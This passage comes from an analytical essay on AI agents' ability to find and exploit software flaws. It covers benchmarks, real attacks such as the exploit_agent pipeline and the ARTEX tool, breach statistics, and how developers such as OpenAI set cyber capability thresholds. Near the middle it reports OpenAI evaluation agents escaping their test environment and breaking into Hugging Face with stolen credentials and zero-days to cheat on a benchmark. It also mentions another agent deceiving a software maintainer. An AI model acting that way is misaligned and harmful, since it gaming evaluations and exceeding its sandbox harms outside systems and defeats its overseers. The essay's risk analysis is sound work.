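However, the survey accepts several kinds of proof that a flaw is real, and a working exploit is only one of them. An A4, C2 rating for proving flaws therefore doesn't mean that an agent writes exploits as well as an expert. The survey also leaves out social engineering and what an attacker does after breaking in.

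Lbath and colleagues had AI agents, mostly built on Anthropic's Claude, search about 53,000 sources and propose the ratings. When two of the researchers rated the 16 most recent entries themselves, they agreed with the agents on the autonomy level of only 10. They then clarified the rules, had the agents rate everything again and checked each step against its sources. This time they agreed on the highest level in 15 of 16 cases, perhaps partly because they were reviewing the agents' answers rather than rating from scratch. The survey has not yet been peer reviewed. Its broad findings don't depend on any single rating, but the exact dates could easily change.

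### From Big Sleep to Mythos Preview

In early 2024, language models mostly performed individual steps in searches that people had designed. Later that year, Google's Big Sleep agent reported zero-days in real software. By October 2026, maintainers had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws on Big Sleep's public list. In 2025, systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found and patched flaws in open-source projects. The organisers had planted flaws for contestants to find, so Lbath and colleagues treat those results as benchmark evidence rather than real discoveries.

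Agents reached A4 in mid-2025. XBOW, a security company's agent, submitted flaws to programmes that reward people for reporting them, and the programmes judged 72% of its 886 closed reports genuine. But XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, so the agent's own accuracy may have been lower. August 2025 is a better date for full autonomy, because that is when an agent for Android apps confirmed 97% of the zero-days it reported.

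This was eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In tests with Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, the company had also reported 112 bugs to the makers of the Firefox browser, who confirmed them all. Mythos Preview's contribution to finding flaws was to search on a much larger scale in code that many people had already examined. Besides the flaw in OpenBSD, it found one in FFmpeg, a video library, that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed for 16 years.

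### Are the reports true, and are the flaws serious?

By the time of Anthropic's progress report in May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

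The model is therefore better at recognising a flaw than at judging its severity. It overrated 31% of the real flaws in this sample. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two samples may have contained different kinds of flaws, but the later one is almost nine times larger and gives less reason to trust the model's ratings.

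VulnCheck, a security company, doubts that so many of the findings are real. Five months into the project, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and even more as withdrawn or duplicates. VulnCheck also points to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Of the five findings Mythos Preview reported there, three were false, one was a harmless bug and one was a vulnerability.

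Neither observation refutes the 90.6% figure. A duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else found first, and a maintainer may leave a real flaw unfixed for lack of time. Lbath and colleagues found that within 90 days, Linux developers fixed only 26% of reports from syzbot, an automated tester that predates AI agents. For curl, if 90.6% of findings are real and errors are independent, at least three of five will be false about 0.7% of the time. Anthropic scanned more than a thousand projects, so we should expect a few results this bad.

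In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier criticises Anthropic for withholding details of the flaws and finds it "fishy" that almost none had patches. Anthropic has a good reason for the secrecy, since attackers could use an unpatched flaw, but it prevents outsiders from checking. To partly address this, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of their secret reports. A hash works like a fingerprint, so when Anthropic releases a report, anyone can confirm that it existed in April. This guards against inventing discoveries later, but it can't show that the secret flaws are serious.

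Some of the evidence comes from the owners of the code. According to CyberScoop, Mozilla said it had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had found in Firefox 148. The vulnerabilities were presumably real, since Mozilla wrote fixes for them. But Mozilla might also have searched harder the second time, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the model.

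The accuracy of AI reports also depends on who sends them. Lbath and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were valid, and curl's maintainer complained of a flood of worthless AI submissions. By October 2026, he described a large volume of high-quality reports, though mostly about flaws of low or medium severity. His change of mind is better evidence than most company announcements because he handles the reports and isn't selling an AI model.

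The CVE list, a catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws, gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2,290 of the new entries list an AI system as the finder. Most list no tool, so AI's real share is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

False reports waste maintainers' time, but they hinder an attacker less, because he can try each exploit and discard those that fail. An attacker who discarded every Mythos Preview finding that the reviewers rejected would still have had more than a thousand serious flaws to work with. The harder question for him is how many of those flaws he could exploit.

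### Turning flaws into exploits

Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits. In one experiment, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs on web pages. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Schneier says Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws. Even if he is right, it was much better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting them in this experiment.

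Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also found and exploited a 17-year-old zero-day in the FreeBSD operating system, with no human help after the initial request. The work took several hours. The exploit let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain file servers without a password. However, the vulnerable code was an unusually easy target because the protections that normally stop this type of attack did not apply to it.

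The model failed to exploit flaws in harder cases. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, it found many flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them from outside. It also found a flaw in a program that isolates cloud customers from each other, but could not produce a working exploit.

It did better at attacks on Linux that start from an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it chained two to four flaws to gain full control. For example, one flaw might reveal where the system keeps important data, and another might let the attacker change that data. These attacks would be useful to a criminal who had phished the password to such an account.

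Anthropic also describes a chain of exploits that takes over the computer of anyone who visits a malicious web page. Mythos Preview found the browser flaws and built the first part of the attack alone, but Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make the attack more serious, so the AI did not build the complete chain on its own.

Most of these accounts come from the company that built the model. Benchmarks give outsiders more control over the test. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report results from three of them:

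| Benchmark | What the model receives | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A flawed version of the V8 browser engine and the patch | 21 of 41 flaws | None with the same set-up; one solved 2 with its own software |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description of the flaw and proof that it is real | 157 of 898 flaws | Opus 4.6 solved 15 |
| SCONE-bench | A smart contract, a program that manages cryptocurrency | All 12 contracts, with eight tries each | None exploited all 12 |

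In ExploitBench, success means running arbitrary code in the engine that Chrome and many other programs use. A program checks 16 intermediate abilities, so a model can't pass by claiming success. Each model had six trials per flaw. For one flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, wrote that he had once discussed the same approach with another expert and dismissed it as too complex.

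ExploitGym covers more kinds of software and grew out of CyberGym, an earlier benchmark in which agents only have to reproduce known flaws. ExploitGym's baseline test allows two hours per flaw and turns off several defences that real systems use, so an exploit that succeeds there may not work in practice. Mythos Preview reached the protected data in 226 of the 898 tasks, but in 69 of those 226 it used a different flaw from the intended one. The benchmark scores those 69 attempts as failures, although it wouldn't matter to a real attacker which flaw worked.

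Both of these benchmarks give the model the flaw at the start, so they don't test whether it can discover a zero-day. SCONE-bench requires the model to find the flaw and exploit it. Its smart contracts come from thefts reported after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have remembered the answers. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. But smart contracts are a special case, because exploiting the program can itself transfer the money.

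Anthropic helped with the tests and ran Mythos Preview itself, although ExploitBench verified the results it reports. All these scores date from May 2026, before Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so they may well understate what the strongest models can do now.

### Models that anyone can download

According to Lbath and colleagues, models with downloadable weights can now also find and prove flaws without help, so companies can't limit these abilities to approved users by restricting access to their own models. In April 2026, Chrome's developers confirmed vulnerabilities reported by an agent using one such model, Kimi K2.5. In October, 94.5% of the reports from a published set-up using DeepSeek V4 Pro on a production codebase proved true.

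The gap in exploit writing also closed quickly. GLM 5.3, a downloadable model released in August 2026, wrote complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts on a benchmark of browser-engine flaws, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. With this many attempts, a two-point difference could easily be chance. Anthropic, which published the comparison, has little obvious reason to exaggerate a rival's strength, but it has an interest in warning about models that lack its access controls.

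An attacker using a model with a 12% success rate can try again. If attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one exploit 72% of the time. The real figure is lower because a model that fails to exploit a flaw once is likely to fail on it again. But attackers with many flaws to choose from can move on to an easier one.

Lbath and colleagues estimate that downloadable models match the scores of closed ones after about eight months across twelve security benchmarks. The delays were longer for finding and proving flaws in real software, at about 10 months to reach C1 and 14 months to reach C2. These are upper bounds because they run until somebody publishes a result, and the model may have been capable of it earlier.

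### Use against real targets

A benchmark gives the model a known target that nobody is defending. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model did significantly better than earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks. But according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, it could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit did not guarantee that the rest of the attack would succeed.

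In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case it had found of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. Several prominent criminals were planning to use it on a large scale. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. Google helped the tool's developers deal with the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

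Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, and did not believe the model was its own Gemini. The exploit's code contained long teaching-style explanations, a textbook layout and a severity score that the AI had apparently made up. The flaw came from an exception the developer had written into the program's security rules. Google argues that language models are good at noticing such contradictions, while fuzzers look mainly for crashes.

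These clues are better evidence that AI wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw. A person could have found the flaw and asked a chatbot to write the code. The type of flaw makes AI discovery more plausible, but people find mistakes in security rules too. Google did not claim that the AI worked alone, and the case could fit anywhere from A1 to A4 on the autonomy scale.

The exploit also required a valid username and password. The criminals would have needed to buy or steal those first, perhaps with a phone call like the one that fooled the help-desk technician. In this case, the zero-day would have made social engineering more valuable.

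If criminals were already using AI to produce zero-days in large numbers, we might expect more flaws to be attacked before they are published. Lbath and colleagues looked for this in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. In each year from 2022 to 2026, between 24% and 30% of the flaws listed within 90 days of publication were listed by the day they were published, with no trend. The lack of a trend makes a large early surge less likely, though the 2026 data cover only flaws published up to mid-July, and the catalogue misses attacks that nobody notices.

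The best evidence that an agent can complete every stage alone comes from a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, in which agents escaped their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI, the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to ExploitGym and broke in to cheat on the evaluation. In one case, a model combined stolen credentials with zero-days to find a way to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers.

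Lbath and colleagues rate this incident as A5, C1 because nobody had chosen the targets and the agents found and exploited unknown flaws over days to weeks. Hugging Face and METR independently confirmed OpenAI's account. The incident goes well beyond the Mythos 5 agent's attack on the software maintainer, which depended on deceiving someone and failed.

The breach is weaker evidence about what an ordinary criminal could do. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), such abilities show most clearly when developers remove the usual safeguards, and OpenAI said the models used a "substantial amount" of computing power. A criminal might not have the same model or budget. We also don't know how many other routes the agents tried without success, so the case shows that an autonomous attack is possible but not how often one would succeed.

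Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the agents' activity on its systems, and OpenAI's team discovered it separately. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A zero-day can get an attacker past a defence, but defenders may still detect what the attacker does afterwards.

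## Is zero-day discovery the right threshold?

Zero-day discovery is a useful warning sign but a poor threshold by itself. It removes a barrier that kept some of the most dangerous attacks rare, but most break-ins never needed a zero-day. In November 2026, Google reported that attackers had automated break-ins with no human involved. The attackers' system was exploiting flaws that software makers had already fixed.

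### The case for the threshold

A zero-day in a company's mail server may let an attacker in even if everyone has a security key and the help desk calls people back. The attack doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake, and there is no patch to install.

A zero-day flaw in a program is present on every server running that program, so an exploit that works on one server will probably work on thousands. An attacker who talks a technician out of a password has to start again at the next company. SecurityBrief UK reports that in 2025 someone claiming to belong to the CL0P extortion gang emailed executives, saying the gang had stolen data from their companies' Oracle business software. According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant saw the malware family CL0P used in this one campaign more often than any other that year.

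Zero-days have also been scarce. Google counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025 and 78 in 2024, according to TechInformed, and the annual total had stayed between 60 and 100 for five years. Among those Google could attribute, companies that sell surveillance tools accounted for more than traditional state espionage groups. Google linked only nine to criminals seeking money, and two of those led to ransomware.

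This is the strongest point in favour of claim B. Spies usually want to stay hidden, so they have reason to use a zero-day on only a few targets. A ransomware gang earns more by hitting as many organisations as it can before a patch appears. If AI gave criminals a steady supply of zero-days, the harm could grow much faster than the number of flaws.

### Humans find zero-days too

Claim A is that deception by agents is an old risk because human con artists already deceive people. By the same reasoning, AI that finds zero-days would be an old risk. Humans presumably found nearly all of the 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, since May 2026 was the first time Google identified an attacker's zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop.

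Anyone who accepts both claims therefore needs another reason to treat the two abilities differently. The obvious reason is scarcity, because AI adds more danger when it supplies an ability that few attackers had.

Scarcity favours B, but it also counts against A. According to earlier research cited in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), finding a zero-day can take an expert months. But the same Google DeepMind paper lists "sophisticated social engineering" beside vulnerability research and exploit development as work that used to limit complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

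A rare skill is a useful threshold only if its scarcity was limiting attackers. If attackers could already get into most places without zero-days, having more of them would change less than their rarity suggests.

### How attackers get in

Two annual reports show how intrusions into organisations begin. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). The breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon combines its own data with data from incident responders, police and industry. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers only targeted attacks that the company itself investigated in 2025.

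TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches in Verizon's sample began with a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, and 13% began with stolen credentials. This was the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report that stolen credentials were not the most common starting point. In Mandiant's sample, software flaws have been the most common starting point for six years in a row.

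Mandiant's figures also show how much the answer depends on the target. The middle column covers all investigations in which Mandiant identified the attackers' route in, and the last column covers attacks on cloud services.

| How the intrusion began | All cases | Cloud cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Both forms of phishing | 17% | 38% |

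Another 16% of the cloud cases began with stolen credentials. Software flaws may matter less in the cloud because the provider can patch its software for all its customers at once. Attackers then go after the people who hold the accounts. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes groups that call IT help desks to get around multi-factor authentication, much like the caller in the first section.

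The figures for all cases probably understate how often attackers use deception. In another 10% of cases, the intruder took over access that somebody else had already gained, and Kutscher writes that those earlier attackers often use malicious advertisements or trick people into running harmful commands. Credentials also matter after the initial break-in. According to Passwork, which sells a password manager, Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches.

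The shares for software flaws include n-days as well as zero-days. Even if all of those flaws had been zero-days, more than two-thirds of the intrusions in each sample would have started another way. Zero-days probably account for a far smaller share than these figures. The law firm Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) describes Verizon's 31% as exploitation of known vulnerabilities.

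A negative mean time between a patch and the first exploitation doesn't show that attackers routinely exploit flaws before they are patched. Kutscher reports that Mandiant's estimate of this mean fell to −7 days, and concludes that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". But if attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean would be −7 days even though nine of the ten were n-days.

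Both reports are limited as evidence about AI. They count intrusions into organisations, so they leave out the private individuals most at risk from deception that is easy to produce. They also cover 2025, and Verizon (2026) says its data predate the latest frontier models.

The figures still support the view of ESET's Tony Anscombe that attackers have easier ways in. He told Computer Weekly that basic internet scans keep finding poorly secured remote-access systems. A gang that will accept any victim has little reason to pay for a zero-day while it can break in through those systems.

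His argument is weaker for an attacker who wants one particular, well-defended target. A spy trying to get into a defence ministry may find every easy route closed, and then a zero-day may be the only way in. Zero-day discovery is therefore a better threshold for attacks on the best-protected organisations than for cybercrime in general.

### Why a patch helps attackers

Attackers can learn something about a flaw from any patch that repairs it. Suppose the maker of the company's mail server releases an update whose only change is to reject sender names longer than 256 characters. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can guess that longer names caused a problem. An attacker can then work out what the problem was and exploit it on servers that still run the old version.

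Google thinks AI is more useful for finding n-days than zero-days, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. An AI looking for a zero-day may have to search a whole program, while one looking for an n-day mostly needs to read the versions before and after the update and the maker's notes.

Speed also makes n-days more valuable. Suppose attackers can reach *M* copies of a program and gain *G* from each break-in. A zero-day works on all of them, while an n-day works only on the share *u* that remain unpatched when the exploit is ready. The zero-day is therefore worth more by

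*M* × *G* × (1 − *u*)

The faster attackers can exploit a flaw after its patch is released, the less they gain from having a zero-day. If 1,000 servers are vulnerable and each is worth $500 to an attacker, a zero-day that reaches all of them earns $150,000 more than an exploit that arrives when 70% are still unpatched. If AI finishes the exploit early enough that 95% are unpatched, the zero-day earns only $25,000 more.

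Organisations patch slowly, which gives attackers plenty of time. In Verizon's data, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, and organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, according to OffSeq's *Verizon DBIR 2026*. Verizon's researchers blamed the rise in exploitation more on this slowness than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

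Attacks can begin within days of a flaw becoming public. In an August 2026 case, two flaws were disclosed in PaperCut, a program that offices use to manage printers, and researchers with AI tools wrote working exploits within a day, according to Hindustan Times. By the fourth day, someone who had probably also used AI was attacking hundreds of organisations. The attacker took control of the most powerful account on one company's network within minutes of getting in.

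### What Google found in November 2026

In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later, it described a system called exploit_agent, which its researchers had discovered on a server that somebody had left open to the internet. The system connects to several language models and works in four steps:

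1. It compares popular web applications before and after a patch.
2. It looks for the flaw that the patch repaired.
3. It writes an exploit.
4. It launches the exploit at sites that still run the old version, without asking anyone to approve the attack.

Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first case Google had identified of an attacker automating the whole sequence, from discovering the flaw to breaking in. "Discovering" here means working out what a patch fixed, which is much easier than finding a zero-day.

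The server held stolen data, so its operator had certainly broken into something. But it also held scripts for guessing passwords, so we can't attribute every break-in to exploit_agent. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* quotes a note in a file on the server that refers to an "exploit_agent pilot", which suggests the operator was still testing the agent.

Some headlines, such as TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, went further than Google did. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, the company still expected sophisticated attacks of that kind to be three to six months away. The four steps end with a break-in, and a person may still have decided what to do afterwards.

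Google also reported that attackers were using free AI tools built for security testers. The best known is ARTEX, which coordinates several agents through the stages of an attack, using whichever language models the operator connects. Its developer published it in July and removed it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. The FBI said some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining administrator access in under three hours. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, they took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

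According to the FBI, ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. This is close to PauseAI's fear that zero-day discovery would give almost anyone a specialist's ability. Yet Google says that ARTEX and similar tools exploit simple flaws, and that the intrusions still depend on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. These tools made unskilled attackers more dangerous without crossing the threshold in claim B.

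The tools generate a lot of suspicious traffic, and the language models sometimes invent details or even targets. Vanderlee still expects attackers to keep using the tools because wider reach will probably make up for a lower success rate. Low-effort deception benefits attackers for the same reason.

Google's description of these intrusions also resembles the argument for claim A, but it concerns attacks on software rather than people. John Hultquist, its chief threat analyst, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale. But he also warned that defenders could fall behind unless they used agents too. By the same reasoning, familiar methods don't make automated deception harmless.

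### Did AI cause the rise in zero-days?

Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, which looks like the surge that claim B predicts, but the monthly average rose only from 8 in 2025 to 11 in 2026. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about nine, so August alone accounts for more than half of the rise.

If attackers find and use flaws independently of each other, the jump is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation. But one attack may need several flaws, as the PaperCut attack did, so a few busy groups could produce a month like August without any general change.

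The count also depends on when people notice attacks. Google's annual totals count a flaw in the year it was disclosed, even if attackers had been using it for much longer. If defenders use AI to find more flaws, they will sometimes discover that attackers were already using them. AI could then raise the monthly figure without giving attackers any new zero-days.

Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public, even if the maker already knew about it. In October, someone published a video of an attack on PHP, a language that many websites use, along with an early copy of the corrected code, before the official patch came out. An attacker who used that material before the patch would count as having exploited a zero-day without having to discover the flaw. Some of the rise may therefore come from faster exploitation rather than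 better discovery.

None of this rules out AI as a cause. A full year at 11 a month would produce 132 zero-days, well above the recent annual range of 60 to 100. Several more months like August would be hard to explain as chance or reporting, especially if the exploits contained signs of AI authorship like those Google found in one zero-day exploit in May. Google has linked that exploit to AI but has not publicly attributed the August total to AI.

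### Which step costs the most?

Rodriguez and colleagues offer a more general way to judge an AI ability. They divide an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's goal, and look for bottlenecks, the stages that take the most time, effort or knowledge. In their framework, an AI ability matters most when it makes one of these bottlenecks much easier. They chose seven common types of attack, including phishing and zero-day attacks, after studying more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. To find the bottlenecks, they used Mandiant's records of past intrusions and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage is compared with the others.

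The following invented costs show how this applies to claim B. All three attacks are on the same company.

| Step | Zero-day | N-day | Call to the help desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the weakness | $60,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Write the exploit or prepare the lie | $30,000 | $9,000 | $100 |
| Use the access | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | $100,000 | $20,000 | $10,200 |
| **Total if AI finds flaws for free** | $40,000 | $19,000 | $10,200 |
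| **Total if AI also writes exploits for free** | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,200 |

If AI made discovery free, the zero-day attack would lose its most expensive step and cost 60% less. It would still be the most expensive of the three attacks, so an attacker with a choice would use another one. The zero-day attack becomes as cheap as the alternatives only when AI also writes the exploit, and it would still work against a company that had installed every patch and trained its help desk perfectly.

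On these numbers, a good threshold would include exploitation as well as discovery. AI is less reliable at exploitation. The result would change if an attacker could reuse the zero-day on a thousand companies, because the $90,000 cost of finding and exploiting the flaw would then be only $90 per company. That favours B, but only when the attacker wants many victims who run the same software and can attack them before the flaw is patched.

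Bottlenecks also shift as AI improves, so an assessment of them goes out of date quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at evading detection and similar tasks, but in only 6.25% of attempts at exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that AI mainly added speed and scale. A year later, Mythos Preview was writing exploits that earlier models could not, so the old exploitation score is a poor guide to current systems.

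The evasion score was also a poor guide to real attacks. Evasion was the model's best result, but the tools Google saw attackers using in 2026 were noisy. The attackers may care more about speed than about avoiding detection, which a test of the model alone would not show.

### Can defenders find the flaws first?

Defenders can use the same discovery tools, and they have a large advantage because fixing a flaw permanently protects everyone who installs the patch. In July 2025, Google said its Big Sleep agent had found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that was known only to attackers, who were about to exploit it. iTnews' *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation* reports that SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it affected users.

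But when defenders find a flaw first, that doesn't help people who don't install the fix, and attackers can study the patch to locate the flaw. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of discovering a flaw by themselves. If nobody fixes it, the expected share of installations exposed is 10%. Now suppose defenders fix it, attackers turn 20% of such patches into working attacks, and 30% of installations are still unpatched when an attack begins. The expected share exposed falls to 6% (20% × 30%).

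If AI lets attackers exploit 80% of patches, the exposed share rises to 24%, which is worse than if defenders had never found the flaw. But AI also helps attackers find flaws on their own. If their chance of discovering this one rises from 10% to 50%, leaving it unfixed exposes 50% of installations, so releasing the patch is clearly better. Faster patching helps in every case. If only 10% of installations are unpatched when the attack begins, the exposed share is 8% even when attackers exploit 80% of patches.

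The balance therefore depends partly on how a product gets its updates. Phones and cloud services can install patches automatically, so defenders should gain a great deal from finding flaws early. Office servers and industrial equipment are harder to protect. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said most of the French supermarket systems that failed in an October 2026 cyberattack were older models that no longer received patches. For their owners, a publicly known flaw is as bad as a zero-day, because there is no fix to install.

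In May, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, asked organisations to take no more than 12 hours, where feasible, to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting on internet-facing systems. Verizon's median of 43 days, which covers a different set of flaws, is 86 times as long. Organisations can't close a gap like that through effort alone, since they patched more in 2025 and still fell behind. AI could find flaws and also write and test patches, but a company may still delay an update that could interrupt its work.

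### What follows for claim B

Under Claim B, we should change our assessment when AI finds zero-days on its own. AI already does this, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents used zero-days against Hugging Face. Anyone who called agents an old risk but promised to reconsider at this point should do so now.

That doesn't mean they should expect agents to be better at deception. Finding a flaw in a mail server is almost no evidence that an agent can fool a technician. The two abilities matter together mainly in mixed attacks, such as the one Google found in May, which needed a valid password as well as a zero-day.

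Supporters of B could respond that "discovery" was shorthand for a stricter threshold, such as an ordinary criminal being able to find and exploit zero-days reliably on defended networks. That threshold would be better because it includes the steps that discovery leaves out. But it would also be a different claim, and it would have given no warning of exploit_agent or ARTEX.

The timing also suggests that attacks did not change when AI became able to discover flaws. By Lbath and colleagues' ratings, AI could do this autonomously by August 2025. Mandiant still did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Google first reported attackers exploiting flaws with no human in the loop 15 months after August 2025, and the system they used relied on patches.

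Part of this delay may come from cost and restricted access. Google called the price of the best models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, but attackers have begun to steal both. In several cases in 2026, intruders ran language models on a victim's cloud account, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Others resell such access for as little as $0.10 per million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. As that barrier weakens, more attackers will be able to afford the long searches that zero-day discovery requires.

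B is therefore right that automating a scarce technical skill should change the assessment, but for most victims, the ability to exploit known flaws matters more than the ability to find new ones. A company that takes six weeks to install a patch is already exposed to AI systems that can exploit known flaws in days.

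## Where do AI developers and laws draw the line?

OpenAI requires its strictest cybersecurity safeguards for a model that can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help. It has no matching threshold for deceiving people. OpenAI lists manipulation as a risk to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, but it has not said how manipulative a model must be to require stronger safeguards. Meta's 2025 framework listed automated scams alongside zero-days.

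### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for cybersecurity, High and Critical.

A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up. It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent security) or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

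A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

The High level doesn't mention zero-days. A model that could reliably attack sites that had not installed a patch, as exploit_agent did, would seem to qualify, because a known flaw is still operationally relevant while people remain exposed to it. But in December 2025 OpenAI explained High more narrowly, as the ability to "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. By that explanation, a model that made quick, noisy attacks through known flaws would not qualify. The framework's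 own wording fits the attacks Google reported in 2026 better than this explanation does.

In general, OpenAI uses High for abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors" and Critical for those that could create a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". This distinction is close to the dispute over old and new risks. OpenAI treats large-scale zero-day exploitation as a new risk, partly because novel attacks are "unpredictable and scarce", which is the scarcity argument for claim B. But it also requires safeguards for a model at High, even if the model only helps attackers do more of what they already do.

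### How persuasion lost its threshold

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had thresholds for persuasion. To reach Critical, a model had to be able to produce content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the new version as having "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

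OpenAI now sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability behind it. The harm must also be severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Cheap, tailored fraud could well count as "net new", OpenAI's term for an outcome that nobody could have achieved with the tools of 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Agents may now make it profitable to deceive people who were not worth the effort before, which would change both scale and cost. Under this criterion, the fact that con artists already exist does not support claim A.

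OpenAI said it dropped persuasion from its framework because the harms were not severe enough. The framework covers harms as large as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The arithmetic supports this decision for ordinary fraud. Even if agents took $5,000 from every victim, they would have to defraud 40 million people to cause $200 billion of damage.

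OpenAI said that many persuasion problems need solutions at a "systemic or societal level". Fortune (2025) reported that the company would rely on its terms of service, restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor how people used released models.

Most of OpenAI's examples are political, unlike a criminal's phone call to a help desk. OpenAI handles fraud through its ordinary safety rules, for example by training models to refuse requests to commit it. A threshold obliges the company to measure an ability before release and to hold the model back until the safeguards are good enough. Under the ordinary rules, by contrast, the company can release a model that is much better at deception than the last one, as long as it expects to refuse or catch most of the people who misuse the model.

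The framework mentions social engineering by name only once, under "Long-range Autonomy", an ability that OpenAI is still studying. An AI with this ability could carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". This is a good description of what the Mythos 5 agent attempted when it got stuck. But the ability has no threshold of its own, and OpenAI treats deception there as one step in an attack rather than as a harm in itself.

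### The first Critical model

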